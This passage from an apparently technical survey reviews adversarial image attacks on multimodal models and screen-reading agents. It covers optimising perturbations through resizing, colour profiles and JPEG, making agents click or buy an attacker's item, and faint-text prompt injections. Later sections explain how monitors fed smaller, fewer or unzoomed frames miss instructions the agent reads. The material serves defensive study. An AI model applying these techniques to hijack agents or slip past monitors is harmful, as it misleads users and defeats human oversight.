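where σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the peculiar parts. If ρ is 0.1, averaging 10 crops reduces the bound to 19 per cent of the original variance, and 100 crops reduce it only to about 11 per cent. This fits the team's finding that 10 crops brought most of the benefit.

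M-Attack-V2 also adds several pictures similar to the target, reuses gradients from earlier steps, and selects surrogate models with more varied patch sizes. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 40 to 61 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40 to 60 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and from 85 to 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable, even to attackers who don't know their pipeline settings.

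*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also varies resolution. Its PRAF-Attack starts with a coarse version of the target picture and adds finer detail in stages, so that the perturbation captures the overall content first. It also matches the surrogates' intermediate layers as well as their final output. The team tested it on 1,000 pairs of pictures, changing each colour value by up to 16 levels. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the descriptions of the altered picture and the target more than 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1.

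| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 44.2% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 52.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 63.0% | 43.8% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 81.3% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

Varying the target's resolution contributes little to PRAF-Attack's advantage. Matching well-chosen intermediate layers inside the surrogates seems to matter more. In a smaller test with 100 pairs and five models, the full method's average success rate was 81.4 per cent. It fell to 77.6 per cent without the resolution stages and to 62.8 per cent without the layer matching.

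These percentages are comparable only within one study. AnyAttack succeeded on GPT-4o 36.3 per cent of the time in Hu and colleagues' test and 0.9 per cent in Wang and colleagues', even though Wang's team allowed larger pixel changes in most of its attacks. The two teams used different target pictures and success criteria.

### From single pictures to agents

The success rates above measure what a model wrote about a single picture, not whether an agent clicked on something or completed an attacker's task. The same is true of the results in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), which cover classification, captioning and questions about pictures. The attack adds up to four altered squares to an image. One square was usually too few to change the meaning of the image, but four were enough.

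An agent's screenshot is a harder target in at least one respect, because the altered picture is only part of the input, whereas in these tests it is the entire input. A 224-pixel picture, the size Li and colleagues used, covers only 2.4 per cent of a 1920 by 1080 screenshot. Random crops prepare a perturbation for shifts of the patch grid, which happen whenever the user or the agent scrolls the page. But they enlarge part of the picture to fill the frame, whereas a web page displays the whole picture in a small area.

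## Altered images on an agent's screen

Since 2025, several teams have tested attacks that place altered images on the web pages and desktops agents use. When the teams had full access to the agent's model, most of their attacks succeeded in well over half of attempts. The attacks almost always failed on unrelated models.

### What shrinking does to a small change

When area averaging shrinks an image by a factor of 2, it cancels out a change that alternates between +8 and −8 levels from one pixel to the next, as it did the vanishing stripes described earlier. If a change of at most 8 levels rises and falls smoothly over 20 pixels, most of it remains because neighbouring pixels hold nearly the same change. Averaging preserves about 99 per cent of it at a factor of 2, 97 per cent at a factor of 3, and 76 per cent at a factor of 8.

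Computed perturbations tend to resemble the first pattern. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, studied perturbations that people add to their own photographs to make image editors fail. The usual methods push each pixel up or down separately, which produces something close to random noise. An anti-aliased downscale by a factor s keeps only 1/s² of the noise's energy (its mean squared change), so the typical change shrinks to 1/s of its size. At a factor of 3, a change of 8 levels becomes less than 3. The same arithmetic applies to perturbations made for an attack.

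Downscaling reduced the measured effect roughly in proportion to the downscaling factor. Guo and colleagues compared edits of protected and unprotected photographs using LPIPS, a score for how different two images look. A perturbation computed at full size changed the edit by 0.157 without downscaling, by 0.077 at a factor of 2 and by 0.044 at a factor of 3.

Resizing weakens an attack much less if the attacker knows the scaling factor. Guo and colleagues prove that with kernels that only average, no full-size perturbation can beat the best one computed at the small size. For area averaging at a whole-number factor, the attacker can match that result by enlarging each pixel of the best small perturbation into a block. At a factor of 3, a 900-by-900-pixel square then has 90,000 positions to alter instead of 810,000.

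### Optimising through the resize

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent. The attacker runs the altered image through the model, follows the gradient towards a lower loss by adjusting the perturbation δ, trims it to the permitted range, and repeats this thousands of times:

δ ← clip(δ − α × gradient, −ε, ε)

Here α is the size of each step and ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value.

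The gradient has to pass back through every operation between the attacker's pixels and the model. Ordinary image libraries don't record how each output pixel depends on the source pixels, so the calculation stops at the resize. The mathematics is no obstacle, because a resize is a weighted sum and its gradient consists of the same weights. Attackers therefore replace the library's resize with an equivalent in machine-learning software such as PyTorch, which does track the dependence. They then solve

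minimise L(f(r(x + δ)), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε,

where x is the clean screenshot, r the resize, f the model, y the chosen output and L the loss. The solution adapts to the resize automatically. With area averaging at a factor of 3, nine source pixels contribute equally to one output pixel, so the gradient moves all nine together and the averaging preserves their shared change.

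An attacker who doesn't know the scaling factor can average the loss over many random sizes, crops or layouts, a method called expectation over transformation. But an image that works well on average can still work poorly at some scales. In Guo and colleagues' test, a protection trained this way scored between 0.473 and 0.518 at factors up to 6, but only 0.382 at 8. Their own method trains most often on whichever scale is currently weakest. An attacker could use the same approach, though Guo and colleagues tested it only on image editors.

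In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) accounted for resizing when they optimised malicious image patches to attack agents that control a Windows desktop. Each patch covered part of a 3239 by 2159 screenshot. One was a 1,000-pixel square in the desktop wallpaper, about 14 per cent of the screen, and another was a 900-pixel image in a social media post, about 12 per cent. Pixel values could change by up to 25 levels out of 255, though the team faded the wallpaper patch towards its edges.

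These agents also used a screen parser, a program that finds buttons and text and draws numbered boxes around them. The parser gives no gradient either, so the team ran it first, optimised the patch on the annotated screenshot, and checked that no boxes appeared over the patch.

The chosen output was a short program that would exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. An attempt succeeded only if the model, from the open-weight Llama 3.2 Vision family, reproduced the program exactly. A patch computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, but never on new screenshots. With randomness in the model's output switched off, it also worked on 57 to 100 per cent of new requests.

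### Colour profiles

Colour conversion, like resizing, changes pixel values. An International Color Consortium (ICC) profile describes how a particular monitor displays colours. The computer uses it to convert a page's colours for that monitor, and a screenshot may record the converted values. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) built this conversion into their attack in *EnvInjection*, later retitled *WebInject*.

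The attacker owns or has taken over an entire web page, and a script on the page adds the perturbation to the displayed pixels. The conversion software gives no gradient, so the team trained a neural network to imitate it for each monitor, using 16,240 pairs of images from before and after conversion. The attacker doesn't need to own the monitor, because many monitor profiles are public. For the next step, resizing, the team used a differentiable method.

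The team tested five small open-weight models on 212 real web pages and 500 synthetic ones, allowing changes of up to 16 levels. In the main test, the attack succeeded only if the agent clicked the exact coordinates of a randomly chosen point, which it did 96 to 98 per cent of the time. When the team computed a perturbation on the screenshot and added it to the page without allowing for the colour conversion, the attack never succeeded on any of the five models.

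That failure is more complete than one might expect. If a profile turns red values of 200 and 208 into 190 and 197, a difference of 8 levels shrinks only to 7. The perturbation was probably fitted to exact pixel values, and the strict criterion did not count a click that landed nearby as a success.

Wang and colleagues targeted several monitors at once by restricting the perturbation to the area that all the screens shared. The success rate fell slightly as they added monitors, up to five, but they tested only on monitors included in the optimisation. An agent in a virtual machine may use a generic profile or none, and an attack prepared for a desk monitor could fail there.

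### Pages that change around the picture

Aichberger and colleagues overcame the failure on new screenshots by optimising one patch over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. The patch then succeeded on new combinations of request and screen every time with randomness off, and 75 to 90 per cent of the time with it on. With randomness off, it also succeeded in 40 to 98 per cent of attempts on a parser that was not used in the optimisation.

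The new screens were not very different, though. Icons moved or other posts changed, but nothing covered the wallpaper patch, and the malicious post always came first in the feed. The experiment shows that the attack can still work when its surroundings change, but not that it would work in a new position or at a different screen size.

A seller in an online shop has less control. The site decides where a product appears and what surrounds it, so the seller cannot know the right coordinates in advance. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoided this problem by attacking the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Their method, PRAC, maximises

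log(attention on the altered picture ÷ attention on the whole screenshot),

averaged over positions and competing products. This objective doesn't mention coordinates, so it remains valid wherever the picture appears.

PRAC changed a product's photograph by at most 8 levels, and the product was shown alongside four others. Across four open-weight models, agents chose the product 83.7 per cent of the time with the altered photograph and 20.7 per cent with the unaltered one. When "Choose this product" was written on the picture instead, they chose it only 35.5 per cent of the time. On a mock booking site with eight listings, where the picture filled less of the screen and the agent had prices and ratings to consider, PRAC's average fell to 50.5 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent without an attack.

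A related problem is that the labels on page elements can change. Many web agents give the model a list of labelled elements, and the model answers with a label. An attack trained to produce "click 3" fails when the site moves the product and its label becomes 5. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called WebMirage. During optimisation, WebMirage rebuilds the page with the adversarial image in different positions among different competing products, and looks up the correct label each time. It also includes a differentiable version of the model's resizing and patch extraction.

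Agent software extracts a short command from the model's answer and discards the rest. Han and colleagues therefore also analysed the software's code and optimised only the words that affect the command, which raised the attack's average success rate from 70.4 to 91.9 per cent.

The tests covered 2,250 tasks with six open-weight models on 13 public websites and a sandboxed shop. An attack succeeded if the browser clicked the attacker's item when the agent would otherwise have picked another. The average success rate of 91.9 per cent comes from page arrangements used in the optimisation. On new arrangements, the rate fell by 2 to 5 points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites. For home services, where photographs are small and requests often depend on written details, it fell by 5 to 8 points, to between 61 and 75 per cent.

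In full runs with SeeAct, one of the tested agents, the agent selected the attacker's item 90.0 per cent of the time and went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider 86.9 per cent of the time. These completed actions are much stronger evidence of harm than a wrong description of a picture.

For safety, Han and colleagues swapped the altered image into the page inside their own browser instead of uploading it. The main test therefore did not include any resizing or compression that the site would apply to an upload.

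### Small regions and other screen sizes

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) confined its attack to a region that a merchant or advertiser might legitimately control. (WebMirage is by a different team.) The region was about 300 pixels square in a 720p screenshot, roughly a tenth of the area. An image generator redrew the region so that it still looked like ordinary page content, while the optimisation steered the drawing towards the attacker's goal. The team then slightly changed the darkest 30 per cent of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice changes.

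The attack simulates pasting the region into the screenshot. It doesn't simulate changes of screen size.

The test used stored screenshots for 163 tasks on real websites. SeeAct first describes its next action and then selects a page element. The strict measure counted an attack as successful only if both the action and the element were the attacker's. By that measure, MIRAGE succeeded in 70 to 97 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. With OpenClaw, an agent framework that predicts the action in one stage, MIRAGE succeeded in 98.5 per cent.

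The evidence that people would miss MIRAGE is weaker. Thirty participants saw it beside another attack and were asked which screenshot looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. Most of the other screenshots contained visible text or a pop-up, so the result shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than those, but not that people would overlook it on its own.

Dai and colleagues report that performance drops when the agent uses a different resolution, but they don't say by how much. They suggest addressing this with random resizing and cropping during optimisation, which they did not test.

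The attack also works better when the picture fills more of the screenshot. Han and colleagues showed agents four candidate images of equal size and varied that size. WebMirage succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time when the altered image filled 10 per cent of the screenshot, 85.3 per cent at 5 per cent and 62.8 per cent at 2 per cent. On a 1280 by 720 screenshot, those areas equal squares about 304, 215 and 136 pixels wide. The researchers optimised a new perturbation for each size, so all three rates are for an attacker who knows how large the picture will appear.

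Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested more directly whether an attack survives image processing. They altered the photograph of one wrong product on a page with five products, and optimised the perturbation to withstand random rescaling, compression, noise and blur. An agent built on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B chose the wrong product on 37 of 60 pages. The team then shrank the photograph to half its width and height, compressed it as a JPEG and enlarged it again. The attack still worked on 31 of the 60 pages.

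So an altered image can still work after a substantial resize if the attacker prepares for it. But this perturbation was visible, changing colour values by up to 64 levels, eight times PRAC's limit. People could still recognise the products, so in a shop listing the images may pass for bad photographs.

### Models the attacker has not seen

All these optimised attacks begin with white-box access to an open-weight model. The table shows their results on models that were not used in the optimisation. Each team defined success differently, so comparisons are useful only within each row.

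| Attack | What the attacker controls | Models used in optimisation | Other open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image patches | 12 to 14% of the screen | 75 to 100% | 0% on one related model | Not tested |
| EnvInjection (WebInject) | Whole page | 96 to 98% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PRAC | One product photograph | 84% (21% without attack) | 35 to 94% on fine-tuned versions | Within a few points of no attack |
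| MIRAGE | One region, about 10% of the screen | 70 to 99% | 8 to 15% | 8% on GPT-5.4, 13% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| WebMirage | One listing image | 85 to 96% | 81 to 94% on close relatives, 5 to 24% on other families | Not tested |

An attack built against one model often works on fine-tuned versions of it. PRAC's success rate barely fell on three of four fine-tuned versions of the models it had targeted, but it fell by 37 to 46 points on the fourth. A company's agent may therefore inherit the weaknesses of the open-weight model it is built on, even if the company keeps its own version private.

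Malicious image patches do not always transfer between models in the same family. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three Llama models together, and it succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time on each. It never succeeded on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training, although the instruction-trained version was among the original three. The result may differ from PRAC's partly because the patch had to make the model reproduce an exact program, which requires dozens of correct tokens in a row, while PRAC only had to shift the model's preference towards one of five products.

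Optimised images have performed poorly against closed models, and the evidence does not show that they can reliably control agents built on current ones. Seip and Hein optimised one picture against three open-weight families and tried it on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where it made little difference. MIRAGE's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 8.4 per cent, lower than the 13.5 per cent for an ordinary written instruction in the same region. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate was 13.2 per cent, barely above the 12.3 per cent for the better of two written instructions. Dai and colleagues also give no rate for untouched pages, where an agent might sometimes choose the same element by chance.

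Crop-trained attacks do change how closed models describe single pictures, but it is uncertain whether they would also work on a crowded page. Seip and Hein tried an earlier attack that, like the crop-trained ones, computes its changes on CLIP models. Agents chose the product with the altered image 19.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the unaltered one. That attack is older and simpler than the best crop-trained methods, so the result does not prove that they would fail, though it is a reason not to assume they would succeed.

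### Faint text

An attacker can also, without optimisation, write instructions in an image that people are unlikely to notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025), a report from the browser company Brave, describes this attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet users can screenshot a page and ask questions about it. The researchers put faint light-blue text on a yellow background in an image. When the user captured the page, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The hidden instructions could then direct the assistant to use its browser tools.

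Chaikin and Sahib suspected that a text-recognition program read the words, but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. They demonstrated the attack but did not give a success rate or measure how many people would miss the text.

The method needs no gradients, model weights or knowledge of the resampling kernel. It uses a colour contrast that is too weak to catch a person's eye but can still be clear to a machine reading the pixel values. It therefore depends far less on the exact pipeline than the other attacks do.

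| Type of attack | What must match the pipeline | What the attacker needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Image-scaling attack | Kernel, output size and pixel positions | Ability to read the revealed text |
| Perturbation for one fixed screen | Colour conversion, resize and surroundings | Weights of the same model |
| Perturbation averaged over many variations | Conditions close to those in the optimisation | Weights of the same model or a close relative |
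| Crop-trained perturbation | Little for single pictures; unclear on full screens | Similarity to open surrogate models |
| Faint text | Enough size and contrast left after resizing | Ability to read the text and willingness to follow it |

Downscaling can still make faint text unreadable. Suppose a letter's stroke is one pixel wide and differs from the background by 30 levels. Area averaging at a factor of 3 reduces the difference to 10 levels, and the letter becomes a third as tall. The attacker can compensate with larger letters and thicker strokes, which keep their contrast when averaged but are easier for a person to notice.

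## Screenshot compression and filtering

Lossy compression changes a screenshot's pixels even when the image keeps its size. Filters such as blurring, which a developer may add as a defence, do the same. In tests published in 2026, compression and blurring each nearly eliminated one attack but had no measurable effect on another. Much of the difference comes from how JPEG compression and blurring treat fine and coarse patterns.

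### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. It then usually halves the width and height of the two colour layers, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour. A one-pixel stroke that differs from its background only in colour therefore loses about half its contrast.

Next, the encoder splits each layer into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to very fine ripples. The strength of each pattern is

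F(u, v) = ¼ × C(u) × C(v) × Σ f(x, y) × cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) × cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

where f(x, y) is the value of the pixel in column x and row y, and the sum covers all 64 pixels. The numbers u and v run from 0 to 7 and give the fineness of the pattern across and down the block. C is 1/√2 for 0 and 1 otherwise.

Almost all the loss comes after the transform, when the encoder divides each strength by a step size from a quality table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step size, so any strength below half a step comes back as zero. Cardiff University's lecture slides *11 JPEG* reproduce the default table for brightness, in which the steps for horizontal waves rise from 11 for the coarsest to 61 for the finest. In most encoders, the quality setting scales this table. Quality 50 usually leaves the steps unchanged, 75 halves them and 90 divides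 them by five.

PNG has no such rounding, so it also preserves any pixel values that an attacker has altered.

### A block worked by hand

This example compares two ways of changing every pixel by 3 levels in a plain grey block with a brightness of 128. The first adds stripes by raising and lowering alternate columns. The second raises the left half of the block and lowers the right half. The table shows what happens to each at quality 50. All other wave patterns have a strength of zero.

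| Horizontal wave | Step | Stripes, before | Stripes, after | Halves, before | Halves, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 (coarsest) | 11 | 4.3 | 0 | 21.7 | 22 |
| u = 3 | 16 | 5.1 | 0 | −7.6 | 0 |
| u = 5 | 40 | 7.6 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| u = 7 (finest) | 61 | 21.7 | 0 | −4.3 | 0 |

The stripes disappear and the block decodes as plain grey. The two halves remain as a slope, with changes of 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 and −4 levels from left to right.

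At quality 75, the step for the finest wave is only 31. The stripes' strength of 21.7 rounds up to a full step, so they survive, distorted and slightly stronger. Stripes of 2 levels would still vanish. In a real picture, a block's content has its own wave strengths, and a small change may push one of them to the next step instead of disappearing. Smooth backgrounds therefore lose small changes more reliably than busy ones.

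### What browser tools produce by default

Tools that control a browser mostly capture screenshots as PNG by default. Puppeteer's *ScreenshotOptions interface* lists PNG as the default for that library, which operates Chrome. Chromium (2017), the open-source project behind Chrome, also defaults to PNG for screenshots taken without a visible window. Chrome's debugging protocol does too, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by React Native.

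Playwright, another browser-control library, also defaults to PNG. If a developer requests JPEG without specifying a quality, it uses 80, as code under review by yury-s (2026) and a colleague shows. At that setting the finest step is about 24, so the 3-level stripes would survive. The full-page screenshot function in chromedp, a Go library, returns PNG at quality 100 and JPEG at any lower value. MDN's *browsingContext.captureScreenshot command* shows a request for JPEG at a quality of 0.8 through WebDriver BiDi, a standard for controlling browsers.

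An agent framework that uses the Puppeteer or Playwright defaults gets PNG screenshots, which are lossless and so don't accidentally weaken an attack hidden in an image. Its developers may choose JPEG instead, or re-encode the screenshot after resizing it. A website may also have compressed an attacker's image when it was uploaded, in which case a PNG screenshot preserves whatever part of the attack survived that compression.

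### An early defence and the attackers' reply

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested JPEG's protective effect on OverFeat, an image classifier that labelled 58 per cent of clean pictures correctly. Perturbations of one brightness level reduced its accuracy to 23 per cent, and compression at quality 75 raised it to 48 per cent. With perturbations of 10 levels, compression raised accuracy only from 9 to 17 per cent.

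When the pixel changes made by compression were shuffled and added to the attacked images, accuracy fell to 7 per cent. Compression was therefore not helping just by disturbing the pixels.

Two years later, *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed the benefit mainly to the loss of fine detail. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that stronger compression restored accuracy only up to a point, after which damage to the picture lowered it again.

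The attacks in these early tests did not account for compression, but attackers can include it in the optimisation, as they do with resizing. Rounding makes this difficult because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a zero gradient doesn't show how to improve the image. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting personal photographs from deepfake software, rounds normally when it compresses the image but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. The optimiser then moves the perturbation into coarse and medium patterns that compression preserves.

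An attack optimised for one JPEG quality setting may fail at another. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that an image optimised for quality 50 fails at quality 75, a milder setting. One possible reason is that the attack comes to depend on how values are rounded at the first setting. For example, a wave strength of 9 rounds to 16 when the step is 16, but to 8 when the step is 8. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) avoids the problem by putting less of the perturbation into fine detail, an approach that doesn't require knowing the quality setting.

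### Two tests with opposite results

In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) altered images to make Qwen-VL answer harmful requests. The alterations draw the model's attention away from its instructions and towards the image. They mainly measured success by whether Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the answer unsafe.

Zhao and colleagues separately tested defences on 100 of their textured scenes, whose letters emerge when the picture shrinks from 512 to 64 pixels. They targeted Qwen2.5-VL and again counted an attack as successful if the model read the words in the small version but not in the original. The table compares success rates in the two studies.

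| Treatment | *Seeing No Evil* | Textured scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 68% |
| JPEG | 6% at quality 90, 6% at quality 50 | 69% at quality 75, followed by area resampling |
| Gaussian blur | 9% with a 3 × 3 filter, 3% with 5 × 5 | 67% |
| Resizing | 10% after shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 67% with area resampling |
| Cropping, then enlarging | 7% keeping 90%, 9% keeping 70% | Not tested |
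| Median filter | Not tested | 67% |
| Random masking | Not tested | 68% |
| Mild random noise | 91% | Not tested |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. For random masking, Zhao and colleagues hid parts of the picture in five different ways and took the majority result.

None of the five filters made a statistically significant difference to the textured scenes. Of the 68 images that worked without a filter, 64 or 65 still worked with each filter, and two to four others began to work. A detector in the same study that compares an image at several sizes did better.

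### Fine signals and coarse signals

The textured scenes withstand these filters because their letters are coarse. In a picture shrunk by a factor of 8, the finest detail that can survive repeats every 16 source pixels. A Gaussian blur with a width of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every P pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/P²).

Zhao and colleagues used a blur with σ = 1. When applied to the full-size picture, this blur preserves 93 per cent of the contrast of a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, but less than 1 per cent of the contrast of one that alternates from pixel to pixel.

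JPEG is just as ineffective against the coarse letters. Area averaging by a factor of 8 turns each 8×8 JPEG block into one pixel, whose value is the block's average brightness. The encoder subtracts 128 from that average, multiplies the result by 8, and stores it as the block's constant (DC) coefficient, rounded to a multiple of the quantization step. At quality 75, that step is also 8, so compression rounds the average to the nearest whole brightness level. The letters pass through almost unchanged, while the leaves or threads that hide them lose some detail.

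Perturbations computed pixel by pixel usually contain much finer patterns, which explains at least part of the drop in *Seeing No Evil*. This also fits the result for mild noise, since random changes of about 5 levels tend to cancel out over many pixels and leave the attack's pattern in place, whereas blurring removes it.

The fineness of the perturbation cannot fully explain why the attack failed. At quality 90, the largest step in the brightness table is only about 24, yet the attack failed as often as at quality 50. The reduced colour resolution may have contributed, but lowering brightness and contrast by 10 per cent, which leaves every pattern in place, also cut success to 16 per cent. The attack was probably fitted closely to exact pixel values and positions. Li and colleagues suggest that spreading the perturbation evenly across the image may help it withstand common transformations,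 but most of their results are evidence against this.

Two gaps limit what a defender can conclude from the low rates. The comparison includes no unaltered picture, so Qwen-VL might have answered some of the remaining 6 per cent of requests anyway. Li and colleagues also left compression and blur out of the optimisation. An attacker who expected JPEG could shift the signal into coarser patterns, as *MetaCloak-JPEG* does.

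### The cost to small text and to agents

Filters cannot distinguish an attacker's fine detail from the fine detail in ordinary text. Suppose a vertical stroke one pixel wide is 10 levels brighter than a mid-grey background. JPEG compression at quality 50 blurs it into a band whose brightest pixels are about 4 to 8 levels above the background, depending on where the stroke falls in its block. This could weaken faint hidden instructions, but could equally damage pale hints in form fields and the labels of greyed-out buttons. Black text on white has far higher contrast and survives much better, with some smudging around the letters.

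Blurring is worse for very small print. In a capital E five pixels high, the three horizontal bars are two pixels apart, and a blur with σ = 1 merges them into a grey patch. Some current models can read letters of about that size in an unfiltered image, so the blur would remove text an agent could otherwise use.

There is little evidence on how compression affects full agent tasks. Li and colleagues tested answers to single requests, and Zhao and colleagues report no filters in their web-agent experiment. Lin and colleagues' shopping test comes closer, but it combined JPEG with shrinking and enlarging, so it does not isolate the effect of compression. A more useful experiment would run the same tasks with PNG screenshots and with JPEG at several quality settings, and count successful attacks and completed ordinary tasks.

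## What a monitor can see

Unlike compression and blurring, which change an image to try to destroy an attack, a monitor leaves the image alone and raises an alarm if it detects one. The attacks it can detect depend first on which copy of the screen it receives.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), the test agents work on a 1920 by 1080 screen but receive only the three most recent screenshots, shrunk to 1280 by 720. A monitor for such an agent could receive the same images, smaller or fewer ones, or full-size screenshots. If the agent can zoom, the monitor might receive the ordinary screenshots but not the enlarged crops.

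### Four monitor views

The table shows what each kind of copy contains in principle.

| Content | Agent's own view | Smaller copy | Full-size source | Overview only, while the agent zooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text that the agent can read | Yes | Often not | Yes | Not if the agent had to zoom to read it |
| Words that only the agent's exact resize reveals | Yes | Only if the two resizes happen to agree | No, but the altered pixels are there | Only if the overview reveals them |
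| Letters made of texture | Whenever the agent can read them | Sometimes even when the agent cannot | Often not | Only if the overview is small enough |
| Details that the agent's resize erases | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Computed perturbations | Altered pixels, no words | Weakened | Altered pixels, no words | Weakened |

These entries are inferences from the arithmetic of resizing. No published study seems to have run one monitor on both full-size and shrunken frames of the same screens and compared the results.

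A monitor that receives the agent's view can read any words the agent can, including those that appear only after the resize. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that shares this view by design, because it examines the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally from its input. But such a monitor cannot see what the resize erased. In an exact collision, where two different images become identical after the resize, it cannot tell them apart however capable it is. It also cannot look for the altered pixels of an image-scaling attack, because the shrunken image is an ordinary picture.

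Checking the same input twice is still useful. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web pages that contained planted instructions. Each model first carried out a user's task on the page, then judged in a separate test whether the page contained an injection. When a model had followed an injection, it flagged that injection in the separate test 74 per cent of the time. The models received the pages as text, so the figure may differ for screenshots.

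### The same text at two sizes

Giving the monitor smaller frames reduces the compute needed, but the agent may then be able to read text that the monitor cannot, such as a planted instruction with capitals 12 pixels high on a 1920-pixel-wide screen.

| Width of the frame | Height of the capitals | Share of the source's pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 pixels | 12 pixels | 100% |
| 1280 pixels | 8 pixels | 44% |
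| 960 pixels | 6 pixels | 25% |
| 640 pixels | 4 pixels | 11% |
| 480 pixels | 3 pixels | 6% |

In the 1280-pixel version, the letters are 8 pixels high, and an agent using a current model can read them easily. In the monitor's 480-pixel frame, they are 3 pixels high, below the threshold of about 4 pixels in Vohra and Xu's reading test. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, so it needs at least five rows of pixels to keep its shape. The monitor would therefore miss most of the instruction, and a more capable model would not help much.

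If 12 pixels is the font size rather than the height of the capital letters, the capitals are only 8 or 9 pixels high on the screen. The agent then receives them at about 6 pixels high, and the monitor at about 2.

A 480-pixel frame can still show that a dialog box has opened or that the agent has moved to an unfamiliar site. It can also reveal some words that are hidden in the agent's larger copy. One of Zhao and colleagues' 512-pixel textured scenes would be 128 pixels wide in the monitor's frame and 341 in the agent's. Models recovered the hidden words about three times as often at 128 pixels as at 336, so the monitor might raise an alarm about words the agent never read.

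A monitor can also save money by checking fewer screenshots, but if it checks every fifth one, it has a one-in-five chance of catching an instruction that appears in only one. Some screens are never captured. When Claude returns several actions at once, Anthropic requires an image only for the screenshot and zoom actions, while a click or typed text needs only a short acknowledgement. A dialog box that opens after the first click and closes after the second may therefore appear in neither the agent's images nor the monitor's, although a person at the display could have seen it.

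### Full-size frames and zoomed crops

A monitor that has the full-size source image can read small print and faint text, and can see details that the agent's resize erased. It will sometimes flag text too small for the agent to read, which wastes effort but does no harm. It is weak against image-scaling attacks, because the hidden words become legible only when the image is shrunk. To find them, the monitor has to check the pixels for traces of the attack or shrink its own copy of the image.

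A monitor can receive exactly the same screenshots as the agent and still miss text that the agent reads by zooming in. Suppose a 3840-pixel-wide screen contains letters 9 pixels high. In a 1280-pixel-wide screenshot they are 3 pixels high, too small for most models to read. If the agent zooms in on a third of the screen's width, they are 9 pixels high again. To read the text, the monitor needs the zoomed-in crops as well.

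### People as monitors

People usually see the source image rather than the scaled copy the model receives, so a well-made image-scaling attack is hidden from them. They can also miss words that are plainly present in the pixels.

In a test with mobile apps, Li, Geng and colleagues (*When Agents See Differently*, 2026) wrote misleading messages in text that differed from its background by only 12 levels out of 255 and added a decoy button for the agent to press. None of their 195 participants noticed the text unprompted.

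The agents were much easier to mislead. Over 546 tasks in 13 apps, they pressed the decoy 67.2 per cent of the time in running apps. That average includes attacks through the text labels that apps provide for screen readers, so the rate for faint text alone could differ. Still, the result suggests that asking a person to watch is a weak defence against this kind of attack.

A phone's screenshot can also contain things that a user can't see on the display. On some phones, an app can draw behind the front camera, and the screenshot includes the pixels that the hardware covers. Li and colleagues put the decoy button in this area, so a person reviewing the recording could see parts of the button that were hidden from the person holding the phone.

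### Detectors that read screenshots

Software can recover some of the faint text that people miss. The detector in *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines text recognition with a measure of how smooth the image is. It reads the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the near-white areas inverted, which makes pale text on white easier to recognise. It then searches the text for phrases meant to make an agent act, such as requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the user's instructions.

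The smoothness measure uses the gradient g, which is how sharply brightness changes at each pixel:

φ = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

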